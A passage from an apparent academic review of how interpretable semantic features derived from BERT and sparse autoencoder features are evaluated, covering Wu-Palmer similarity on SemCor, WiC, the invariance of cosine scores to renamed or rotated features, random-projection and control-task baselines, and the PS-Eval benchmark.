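Here s₁ and s₂ are two senses, c is the most specific category that contains both, and depth is the number of levels from the top, counting the top as 1. Two uses with the same sense have a similarity of 1, because c is then the sense itself. The similarity falls towards 0 as the shared category becomes more general.

The following paths come from a shortened version of WordNet's tree.

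| Sense | Path from the top | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| *chicken*, the bird | entity, physical entity, whole, living thing, animal, chicken | 6 |
| *chicken*, the meat | entity, physical entity, matter, food, chicken | 5 |
| *bat*, the mammal | entity, physical entity, whole, living thing, animal, bat | 6 |
| *bat*, the club | entity, physical entity, whole, artefact, implement, bat | 6 |

The two senses of *chicken* meet at "physical entity", which has depth 2, so their similarity is 4/11, or .36. The two senses of *bat* meet one level lower, at "whole", so theirs is 6/12, or .50. The full tree has more levels, but the branches meet at the same categories.

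This order is odd, since the meat comes from the bird and the two kinds of bat are unrelated. The formula measures only how close two senses are in a classification of things. Nair and colleagues point out that WordNet does not record how a word's senses relate to one another, so it doesn't distinguish homonymy from polysemy.

### The SemCor experiment

In a four-step experiment, Chronis and colleagues used Wu-Palmer similarity to test derived features on SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked words with their WordNet senses. They chose SemCor over WiC because it let them compare close senses with distant ones. For *right*, for example, SemCor distinguishes the sense "something due to a person" from the sense "the side that is south when one faces east".

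1. Collect occurrences of nouns from SemCor, with at most 30 for any one sense of a word.
2. Compute the derived features of each occurrence from its BERT vector.
3. For pairs of occurrences of the same noun, compute the cosine between their derived features and the Wu-Palmer similarity between their labelled senses.
4. Correlate the two sets of similarities across all pairs.

This gave 1,045,966 pairs from 8,021 nouns. Chronis and colleagues compared three ways of computing the features: a linear regression designed for correlated inputs (partial least squares), a neural network, and label propagation, which passes features between neighbouring points in a network of embeddings. They trained each method both on single average vectors and on clusters of occurrences. The table gives the better of the two correlations.

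| Method | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | .41 | .42 | .28 |
| Neural network | .36 | .42 | .30 |
| Label propagation | near 0 | .10 | near 0 |

The same analysis on the raw BERT vectors gave .41, so the McRae and Buchanan features separated senses about as well as the embedding they were derived from. The Binder features did worse, as one would expect if a coarser feature set cannot express some of the differences between senses.

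Label propagation had predicted the norms of unseen words about as well as the other methods, with a precision of .32 on the McRae norms against .34 for the best regression, but its features hardly reflected the sense of a word in context. Chronis and colleagues explain that it returns the features of the nearest stored point, which is often the same for different uses of a word. A type-level score would not have revealed this failure, so the experiment, like WiC, is useful for rejecting methods.

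### What a correlation of .41 means

Pearson's r, the correlation that Chronis and colleagues used, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the Wu-Palmer similarity of pair i, yᵢ is the cosine between its derived features, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other, which is about 17% for r = .41 and 9% for r = .30. Suppose someone draws two pairs of occurrences at random and guesses that the pair with the more similar senses also has the more similar features. If both quantities followed bell curves, the guess would be right about 63% of the time with r = .41, against 50% by chance.

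It is hard to say whether .41 is good, because nobody knows what correct features would score. People have not rated the features of nouns in SemCor. Even perfect ratings would score well below 1, partly because all pairs with the same sense have a Wu-Palmer similarity of exactly 1, however much their features differ.

Those same-sense pairs also make it harder to show that the features reflect degrees of similarity. They are at the top of the similarity scale, so features that only separated "same" from "different" would produce a positive correlation even if they could not tell close senses from distant ones. Repeating the analysis without same-sense pairs would test whether the features reflect degrees of similarity, but Chronis and colleagues report one correlation over all pairs.

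They also report p < .0001 for every result. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the true correlation were zero. With over a million independent pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√1,045,966, or .001, so even a correlation of .004 would reach p < .0001. Label propagation's correlations also reached it, though they were of no practical interest. The p-values therefore show only that the correlations are not exactly zero, which was already likely.

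Even that calculation overstates the precision, because the pairs are not independent. A noun with five senses and 30 occurrences of each yields 11,175 pairs, and each of its 150 occurrences belongs to 149 of them. Fewer than a hundred such nouns could supply all the pairs in the experiment, so the result may depend heavily on a few common words with many senses. Resampling whole nouns instead of pairs would give a more realistic error range.

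SemCor's labels add further noise. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and an open Google model, Gemma 4, relabel the corpus, and each model's labels differed from about 21% of the existing ones. The rate was about 30% for verbs and much lower for nouns, the only words Chronis and colleagues used. Many of GPT-5.5's changes were probably corrections, because three older WSD systems improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original human-labelled test data after training on its labels.

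### Why concrete words do better

Chronis and colleagues found that the correlations were higher for concrete nouns than for abstract ones. The gap was largest for McRae features and smallest for Binder features. The norms may be part of the reason, since the McRae set covers concrete nouns and has few features that suit abstract nouns such as "idea" or "right". But raw BERT vectors, which don't use norms, showed the same pattern, so the norms cannot fully explain it.

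Chronis and colleagues suggest that abstract words vary more in meaning because they tend to have many senses. They also ask whether BERT's vectors for these words mainly reflect something other than word sense. The features could still be plausible. For *haunt* in a sentence about a place that demons were said to visit, the Buchanan features included "dead", "bad" and "place". The low correlation for abstract nouns may thus partly reflect WordNet's tree, where placing an abstract sense depends more on the editors' judgement than placing a bird or a tool does.

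### Human judgements of similarity

Asking people how closely senses are related avoids relying on the tree. Nair and colleagues showed 105 students the senses of 32 English words, with definitions and example sentences. The students arranged each word's senses on a screen, putting related senses close together and unrelated ones far apart. Nair and colleagues averaged the distances across students and compared them with BERT, representing each sense by the average vector of its occurrences in SemCor.

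The human and BERT distances had a Spearman rank correlation of .565 (95% interval .459 to .655), compared with .062 for randomly generated arrangements. Homonymous senses were further apart than polysemous ones in both the students' arrangements and BERT's distances.

This does not show that human judgements match BERT better than WordNet distance does, because the two studies measured the match differently. Nair and colleagues compared averages for whole senses, which removes much of the noise in single occurrences, while Chronis and colleagues compared individual occurrences and used a different correlation. Nair and colleagues also did not test Wu-Palmer similarity against their students' arrangements, so their study does not show how often that measure goes wrong in the way it does for *chicken* and *bat*.

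Even perfect data on how related two senses are would be an imperfect guide to their features. People see the two senses of *chicken* as related because the meat comes from the animal. But a live chicken moves and makes noise, while chicken meat has a taste and a temperature, so correct features should differ a good deal between the two senses. The low Wu-Palmer value of .36 may reflect this difference better than a judgement that the senses are closely related.

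Sense-level judgements also miss changes like the one in *lemon*, because both uses belong to one sense. In Usim, a dataset by Erk and colleagues, people instead rate how similar two uses of a word are on a scale from 1 to 5. The two uses of *lemon* could receive a 4. Philippov and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that people's judgements of word meaning are graded rather than categorical.

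Graded ratings have problems too. The Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset has 2,003 pairs of words in sentences, each with ten similarity ratings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados calculated that two raters' scores correlated at only .35 on average, and that a single rater's scores correlated at .52 with the average of the others. Word2Vec reached .65 even though it ignores the sentences, because only 8% of the pairs compare a word with itself. The dataset therefore mostly tests whether a method can tell different words apart. *CoSimLex* (2019) also collects graded judgements of different words in context. It criticises the Stanford dataset for showing raters two unrelated contexts at once, and WiC for missing the continuous effects of context.

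Usim-style ratings are better for evaluating derived features than any of the sense labels, because they can reflect a change in meaning within the same sense. But each rating is a single number for the whole comparison. If people give the two uses of *lemon* a 4, the rating does not show whether they were thinking of smell, touch or weight, and derived features could match it by changing any of the three.

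## Why a good similarity score does not confirm the feature names

Many different sets of features can produce the same similarity score for two uses of a word. The other premise of the argument from WiC is that incorrect features would probably fail the test. This is false for at least one large class of incorrect features, because features with the right values but the wrong names get exactly the same score as correct ones.

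### Swapped names and rotated features

Suppose the only derived features are Vision, Audition and Harm, and three uses of *fire* have these values (the numbers are invented):

| Use | Vision | Audition | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fire destroyed the shop | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| the fire lit up the hillside | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| enemy fire woke them in the dark | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Each row is a vector of length 5. The cosine is .96 (24/25) between the shop and the hillside, .48 (12/25) between the shop and the enemy fire, and .36 (9/25) between the hillside and the enemy fire. With a cutoff of .7, a program would group the two burning fires under one sense and separate both from the enemy fire, as most people would.

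If the names Vision and Harm are swapped but the numbers stay where they are, the gunfire in the dark has a Vision of 3 and a Harm of 0, so a reader would conclude that it was visible and harmless. Every cosine stays the same, because the formula uses only the numbers. Reordering the columns does not change the cosines either, because a cosine adds up the products of matching numbers, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

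In Experiment 3, the cosine was the only input to the logistic regression. Swapping feature names between columns doesn't change the cosine, so it would not change the cutoff or any WiC decision. There are 65!, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, ways to assign 65 names to 65 columns, and all of them score .67, even though nearly all of them describe the words falsely.

Reordering the columns is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the whole space. Such a transformation multiplies every vector by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so

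(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv = u · v

Setting v equal to u shows that lengths also stay the same, so the cosine does too. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees in the plane of Vision and Harm turns the shop fire's (3, 0, 4) into (−0.71, 0, 4.95) and the hillside fire's (4, 0, 3) into (0.71, 0, 4.95). Their cosine is still .96, but the Vision column now contains the old Vision minus the old Harm, and the Harm column contains their sum (both divided by √2). A negative value would look wrong on a scale from 0 to 6, but swapping the two names would be harder to notice because every value would stay within the scale.

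Researchers have long known that a good similarity score doesn't show what the components of a static embedding mean. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, rotated Russian embeddings because rotation can make the components easier to interpret without affecting the quality of the model. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) compared several rotations of the same 300-dimensional embeddings on word similarity and analogy tasks. The scores were identical when all 300 dimensions were used.

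Researchers therefore need a different test to find out whether a rotation has made dimensions more readable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the word intrusion test used by Park and colleagues. An annotator sees six words, five of which should be related because they score highly on the same dimension, and tries to pick out the sixth. Rotating the dimensions changes the result, but swapping their names does not, because the annotator never sees the names. The test can therefore show that a dimension is coherent, but not whether "Harm" is the right name for it.

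### Errors that do change the cosine

Some errors do affect similarity scores. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) showed that the only linear transformations that leave all cosines unchanged are orthogonal ones, uniform scaling, and combinations of the two. Stretching one dimension more than another can therefore change the cosines. If a faulty network doubled every Harm value in the *fire* example, the three cosines would become .97, .78 and .69, and the shop fire and the gunfire would then count as the same sense at a cutoff of .7.

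However, the score could also rise. Carrington and colleagues studied embeddings that fit their training text equally well and differ only in how much each dimension is stretched. These embeddings get different scores on word similarity tasks, and some arbitrary stretches score higher than the usual choice. Stretching the derived features unequally could likewise raise the WiC score while making the values less accurate, for instance by exaggerating features that happen to differ between senses.

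*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosines of some learned embeddings can be arbitrary because training does not fix the scale of each dimension. Derived features are less exposed to this problem because human ratings fix each feature to a scale from 0 to 6, but WiC does not contribute to this protection.

Similarity scores remain a common way to rank interpretable embeddings. For example, *LDIR* (2025) builds text embeddings from 200 or 500 anchor texts and reports a score of 82.82 on text similarity, compared with 77.60 for the best earlier interpretable method. This is good evidence that embeddings can have interpretable dimensions without losing much performance. But if the score is based on cosines, as is usual for this task, assigning the anchor texts to the wrong dimensions would not change it.

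### Random projection

One could object that permuted features are an artificial case, because they still contain all the right numbers. A more demanding comparison would use features whose numbers have nothing to do with vision, sound or harm.

Random projection multiplies each BERT vector by a matrix of random numbers with, say, 65 rows and 1,024 columns. Each of the 65 outputs is a random weighted sum of all 1,024 inputs. Nobody could name these outputs sensibly, yet the projection preserves the distances between vectors quite well.

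To see why, draw every entry of R independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/k, where k is the number of rows. For any vector x, each output has mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/k. The squared length of the projected vector is the sum of k squared outputs, so on average it is

E‖Rx‖² = k × ‖x‖²/k = ‖x‖²

The projection therefore preserves squared lengths on average. The sum has k independent terms, so its errors partly cancel, and its relative spread is √(2/k). The same result applies to the distance between two occurrences u and v if we take x = u − v. The projected distance is typically within about 9% of the original with k = 65 rows, and within about 4% with 256.

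Cosines behave similarly. For an original cosine ρ, the typical error is about (1 − ρ²)/√k. If two occurrences of *arm* have a cosine of .6 in BERT, their cosine after random projection to 65 dimensions would usually be between .52 and .68. The error does not depend on the number of original dimensions, so 65 random sums of 1,024 numbers preserve a cosine as well as 65 random sums of 100.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) point out in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The columns of R are therefore nearly at right angles to each other when R has many rows. They also have nearly equal lengths, so R is close to a rotation, which would preserve cosines exactly. With only 65 rows, the approximation is rough.

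Coenen and colleagues also tested random projections on word senses. They averaged the BERT-base vectors of each sense in SemCor and assigned every new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. They then trained a matrix to bring occurrences of the same sense closer together and push different senses apart, and compared it with a random matrix of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of occurrences assigned the correct sense.

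| Dimensions | Trained projection | Random projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (full size) | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The Binder set has 65 features, so the closest comparison is a random projection to 64 dimensions. It scored 68.00, about three points below the original vectors, whereas a random projection to 256 dimensions lowered the score by little more than a point. The 64-dimensional random projection kept roughly half of BERT's 6.3-point lead over the most frequent sense, while the trained projection kept about 86%. At 32 dimensions, the random projection kept none of that lead.

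Sense scores can therefore distinguish meaningless features from useful ones when there are few features. But the difference is modest, and Turton and colleagues would have had trouble detecting it. If a random projection also lowered BERT's WiC score by three points, the result would be about .65, compared with .67 for the derived features and .68 for raw BERT. With 638 pairs and two methods whose answers differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points, so neither gap would be distinguishable from chance.

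The drop on WiC could be larger or smaller than three points, because Coenen and colleagues used a smaller BERT model with 768 dimensions, and their test, unlike WiC, does not depend on a single cutoff. Turton and colleagues did not run a random projection, so we don't know how often such features would pass their test. Even a clear win over random projection would not show that the feature names are correct, because the permuted features would win by the same margin.

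### What parity with BERT means

The derived features did about as well on WiC as the BERT vectors behind them. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what this can show. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the correct answer, R is the representation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. In WiC, half the pairs are "same", so the uncertainty at the start is one bit. The inequality is that for any function c,

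I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

The 65 features are computed from the BERT vectors, so they cannot contain any information about word sense that the vectors lack. Matching BERT's score shows that the networks retained this information. It came from BERT rather than the human ratings, and the feature names do not affect the score.

The features are derived from all of BERT's layers together, so they could contain more information than any single layer, but not more than all 24 layers and the input embeddings combined.

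Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) apply the inequality to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a word than the sentence does. If no two occurrences ever get identical vectors, they also contain no less, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. By this measure BERT adds nothing to plain text, but it does change how easily a simple method can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no rigorous measure of this ease, with one possible exception.

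A WiC score also reflects how easily information can be extracted. An accuracy of .68 on a balanced two-way choice guarantees only about .10 bits of information out of one bit, and .67 guarantees about .09. Both representations may hold far more information than a single cosine reveals. The inequality also does not apply directly to cosine scores. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes that an invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a representation but can change its cosines. This is why the trained projection to 512 dimensions scored slightly higher than the full vectors in the table above. If derived features beat BERT on WiC, it would mean that the networks had made word-sense information easier to extract, but it would not be evidence for or against the feature names.

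Chronis and colleagues also found that their best derived features only matched BERT. They conclude that their training "does not lead to catastrophic information loss about word tokens", which is about as strong a claim as the comparison supports.

### Control tasks

The small network between BERT and the score may also account for part of the result. The networks that produce derived features are probes, supervised models that predict some property from a representation. A flexible enough probe may learn the task by itself and succeed with almost any representation that identifies the word.

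Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is predicting parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word type a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. *Dog* might be a preposition in every sentence. No representation of grammar helps with such labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

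selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a contextual language model that preceded BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

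Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with a random baseline, a representation in which some part that should be learned is fixed at random. They replaced ELMo's context layers with a network whose weights were random and untrained. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the real tags using this baseline and 96.6% using ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing useful. Selectivity was 20.6 for the baseline and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the baseline's score depended more on recognising words.

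Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks partly because they see no difference in principle between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. The probe can only use information already in the representation, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates that information. They also find the random tasks too unlike language. A control task gives each word one label, although real words are ambiguous, and its best solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Favouring selectivity therefore means favouring probes that are bad at memorising, even though memory is a normal part of knowing a language.

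An alternative is to compare a contextual representation with the same representation stripped of its context, and measure how much information the context adds. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT beat static fastText vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the gain in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical relations between words, the English gain was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, or about 12%, the largest of the eleven languages. WiC is a better test of context than either task, because static vectors of the target word cannot beat guessing on it.

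The objection about information is correct but matters less for interpretable features than for BERT. Any extraction method is acceptable for testing whether a BERT vector contains information about harm. But a reader who sees a Harm value of 4.1 has only the probe's output, and needs to know whether the probe computes harm or something that usually occurs with it. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which effects in their own method come from the language model and which come from the probe.

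Later work has not settled the dispute, and the method is still in use. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representation. The message is longer when the probe must memorise many arbitrary facts, so the measure includes the effort of extraction and needs no tuning for selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, contrary to the paper's other evidence. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy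 in context.

### Shuffled ratings as a control

Memorised ratings cannot explain the type-level scores of derived features, because those scores come from words absent from training. Randomly shuffling the ratings among the Binder words would give an expected R-squared of zero or below on unseen words. Tikhomirova and Wulff's shuffled control follows the same logic.

WiC has no such safeguard because it contains no feature ratings. A useful control would train the same networks on the shuffled ratings and score their output on WiC. The feature values would be wrong for almost every word. But a network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs whatever it has learned, so these features might behave much like a random projection and still separate many senses. If they scored .65, the real ratings would have contributed at most two points to the .67.

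*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a paper from a different area, uses a control that shows how to make the comparison more precise. Its probes predicted whether inserting a hidden state from a model's reasoning into another run would succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For one of the two models, the average advantage was .284 in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

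The equivalent control for words would shuffle labels only among occurrences of the same word. Knowing that the word is *arm* would then not help, so a probe could beat the control only by using the sentence. For feature values, this control requires ratings of several occurrences of each word, which the Binder norms don't include.

### The case for combining WiC with type-level scores

Turton and colleagues did not rely on WiC alone, and it is unfair to judge it as if they had. Type-level accuracy tests exactly what WiC misses. Suppose that the networks predicted every rating perfectly but someone swapped the names Vision and Harm. If both features have the same mean and spread across words and correlate at r, then each swapped feature would score

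R² = 2r − 1

Swapping the names of two unrelated features gives an R-squared of −1, far worse than guessing the mean. If the features correlate at .9, the R-squared is .8, so a swap of two near-synonyms such as Pleasant and Happy could go unnoticed, but it would mislead readers very little. The positive R-squared scores in Experiment 1 therefore rule out any large mix-up of names at the level of words.

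Unlike type-level accuracy, WiC can detect when a method gives good features for words but ignores the sentence, as the SemCor experiment did with label propagation. Together, the two evaluations' results seem to cover both requirements, that the names are right and that the features respond to context.

What neither test covers is whether the features respond to context under the right names. A small invented example shows that features can pass both tests and still fail here. Suppose that *blade* occurs equally often for a knife and for grass:

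| Use of *blade* | Correct Vision, Audition, Harm | Misassigned Vision, Audition, Harm |
|---|---|---|
| drew a blade | 3, 1, 5 | 5, 1, 3 |
| a blade of grass | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| average of the two | 3, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 3 |

Both versions have the same average, so both would get a perfect type-level score if human raters also gave *blade* the values 3, 1 and 3. The cosine between the two uses is .76 in both versions, so they also lead to the same WiC decision. But the version with misassigned features describes the knife as more visible than the grass and no more harmful. The cosines match exactly here because *blade* has the same average for Vision and Harm. With unequal averages, the cosines would differ somewhat, but the straight-line distance between the two uses would still be the same in both versions.

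A trained network is unlikely to make an error this neat, because it applies the same function to averaged vectors and single occurrences. It is more likely to rely on topic. Words for harmful things tend to occur in sentences about war and crime, so a network could predict Harm well for averaged vectors partly by detecting those topics. It might then give "arm" a high Harm value in "The soldier raised an arm to wave", even though the gesture is friendly. Averaging over many sentences about arms would hide the error, and the error would even improve the WiC score whenever a change of topic coincided with a change of sense.

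A word's BERT vector picks up meaning from the surrounding text. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that used the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". They counted an occurrence as misclassified when its final-layer vector was closer to the average vector for the other sense than to the average for its own. The misclassification rate was 2.43% in the separate sentences and 8.23% in the joined ones. The effect is limited, but joining the sentences moved the vectors towards the wrong sense on average. If a network predicts Harm from such a vector, its prediction may partly reflect the harm of a neighbouring phrase.

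Label propagation's failure on SemCor is more direct evidence that type-level accuracy does not always carry over to words in context. For the Binder norms, the table lists the SemCor correlations beside the mean squared errors (lower is better) that Chronis and colleagues report for unseen words. It uses the versions of each method trained on clusters of occurrences.

| Method | Squared error on word ratings | Correlation with sense similarity |
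|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.82 | .30 |
| Label propagation | 0.96 | −.03 |
| Partial least squares | 2.32 | .28 |

Label propagation was typically off by about one point on the rating scale, and partial least squares by about one and a half. Anyone choosing between them by type-level accuracy would pick label propagation, which barely distinguishes between a word's senses. Chronis and colleagues say this is partly because BERT's vectors for different uses of a word are very similar.

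How far the support carries over probably depends on the size of the shift. If the weapon sense of *arm* moves its vector close to those of *gun* and *sword*, the networks have been tested against human ratings in that region, so a high Harm value deserves some trust. When *lemon* shifts slightly between contexts about peeling and packing, the ratings of other words don't help much in judging whether Smell should rise by three points or half a point.

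### Baselines for a fair test

Most of the missing comparisons would take little extra work because they reuse the same networks, sentences and sense labels. The table lists what each comparison removes and what it would mean if the derived features did no better.

| Baseline | What it removes | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Average static vector of each sentence | The identity of the target word | Comparing topics is enough |
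| Raw source embedding | The human ratings | The features retained sense information and made it no easier to use |
| Random projection to 65 dimensions | Any learned link to features | Any compression of this size would do |
| The same networks on an untrained language model | What the model learned from text | Recognising the surrounding words is enough |
| Networks trained on shuffled ratings | The link between words and their ratings | The ratings did not improve the score |
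| Permuted feature names | The correct names | The test has no bearing on the names |
| Features shuffled among uses of one word | The link to the sentence | The features describe the word in general |

Researchers have made a similar comparison by freezing some parts of sparse autoencoders at random. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a few active features.

The proof already shows that shuffling the feature names does not change the score on any test that depends only on cosines, so there is no need to try it on WiC. Shuffling is more useful for checking a proposed test, because a score that it cannot lower is not evidence that the names are correct.

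A random matrix can score well by chance, so each random baseline needs many draws. Researchers should choose layers in the same way for every method, using the training pairs rather than the pairs that supply the final score. The test set must also be large enough. If two methods give different answers on a fifth of the pairs, a researcher would need about 1,700 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than two and a half times as many pairs as the WiC development set contains.

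## Testing sparse autoencoder features with ambiguous words

Psychologists choose the names of derived features first, and a network then learns to predict the features' values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of features from a language model's activations (the vectors inside its layers), and researchers then try to work out what each feature means. Nobody has rated words for these features, so researchers have used WiC as a substitute here too.

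### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single dimension of an activation often responds to several unrelated properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, with each property given its own direction and only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions. It encodes each activation as a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, then reconstructs the activation from that vector.

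Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers. The encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here x is the activation, W is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. By default, f(x) has 32 × 768 = 24,576 entries, one for each feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction dᵢ per feature, weighted by how active the feature is:

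x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.05, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.1 to the total, so training tends to switch the feature off unless it reduces the squared error by more than that. The directions have a fixed length because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

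The penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. Two later designs try to avoid this and get a lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

### Features without labels

The Binder norms give *violin* a rating for Audition, so researchers can hide that rating and compare a network's prediction with it. There is no such rating for an SAE feature, such as feature 9,412, either for *violin* in general or for *violin* in a sentence. The feature had no meaning before training, and another training run might not produce it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) cites work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features.

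After a sparse autoencoder has learned its features, a language model usually names each one by reading passages in which it is highly active and writing a short description. These descriptions can be wrong even when the feature is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that ranked a random Italian example above a random non-Italian one 98.9% of the time, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

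### PS-Eval

Minegishi and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE features separate the meanings of a word. Their test, PS-Eval, has four steps.

1. Select WiC pairs whose target word is a single token (unit of text) for GPT-2 small. This gives 1,112 pairs, half of them "same" and half "different".
2. Run both sentences through the model and extract the target word's activation at one layer, by default the fourth.
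3. Encode both activations with the SAE and note the most active feature in each.
4. Answer "same" if it is the same feature both times, and "different" otherwise.

For example, *space* means different things in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth, so the most active feature should differ. The feature should be the same in the sentence about teeth and in one about an open space in a jungle, where the word also means a gap.

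A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a publicly available GPT-2 small SAE and were reconstructed from its rounded scores.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 523 | 345 |
| Different top feature | 33 | 211 |

The SAE correctly classified 94% of the "same" pairs (recall) but only 38% of the "different" pairs (specificity). In most pairs where a word such as *space* changed meaning, the most active feature stayed the same.

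PS-Eval counts such cases as failures to find monosemantic features, meaning features with a single function. But a feature that responds to the word *space* in any sentence also has a single function. If that feature is always the most active, the SAE classifies every pair with that word as "same". PS-Eval therefore tests whether the most active feature is specific to a word sense, which is narrower than testing whether features are monosemantic.

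### Rotation changes the score, but names do not

Unlike a cosine, the PS-Eval score depends on the directions of the axes. In the earlier *fire* example, the fire in the shop had the values (3, 0, 4) and the fire on the hillside had (4, 0, 3). The largest value is in the third column for the shop and the first column for the hillside, so PS-Eval would classify the pair as "different". After the 45-degree rotation, the values are (−0.71, 0, 4.95) and (0.71, 0, 4.95). The third column now has the largest value in both, so the classification changes to "same", although the cosine is still .96. PS-Eval can therefore test whether individual features line up with word senses, which a cosine over the whole vector cannot do.

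PS-Eval compares the positions of the two top features without using their descriptions, so every permutation of the 24,576 descriptions gets the same score. It doesn't use the decoder either, so shuffling the decoder's directions after training would ruin the reconstruction without changing the score.

Minegishi and colleagues examined meaning separately, with a method called the logit lens. They multiplied the direction of the top feature by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then listed the words with the highest scores. For *space* in the astronaut sentence, the list included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For *space* meaning the gap between the teeth, it included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

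The results for *save* are less convincing. One sentence is about saving time, and the other is about a woman who saves family photographs in a drawer. The top words for the second sentence's feature included "Cache", "TOR" and "Marcos", and Minegishi and colleagues interpret the feature as saving data in a technical sense, which doesn't fit photographs in a drawer. PS-Eval would count this pair as a success because the two top features differ, but a reader who trusted that interpretation would misunderstand the sentence.

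Minegishi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the two lists for *space* without the sentences. It correctly answered that the meanings differed, but described the first as a vehicle for travel in outer space. They consider this consistent with human intuition. It is a single preliminary example, and it again shows that GPT-4 can correctly judge two meanings to be different while describing one inaccurately.

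### Scores of public SAEs

The table compares the public SAEs with always answering "same".

| SAE | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | .66 | .73 | .94 | .38 |
| Pythia 70M | .51 | .59 | .72 | .32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | .52 | .60 | .74 | .30 |
| Always "same" | .50 | .667 | 1.00 | .00 |

With 1,112 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near .50 is about 1.5 percentage points. The GPT-2 result is clearly above chance. The other two results are not distinguishable from chance, and their F1 scores are lower than the score from always answering "same".

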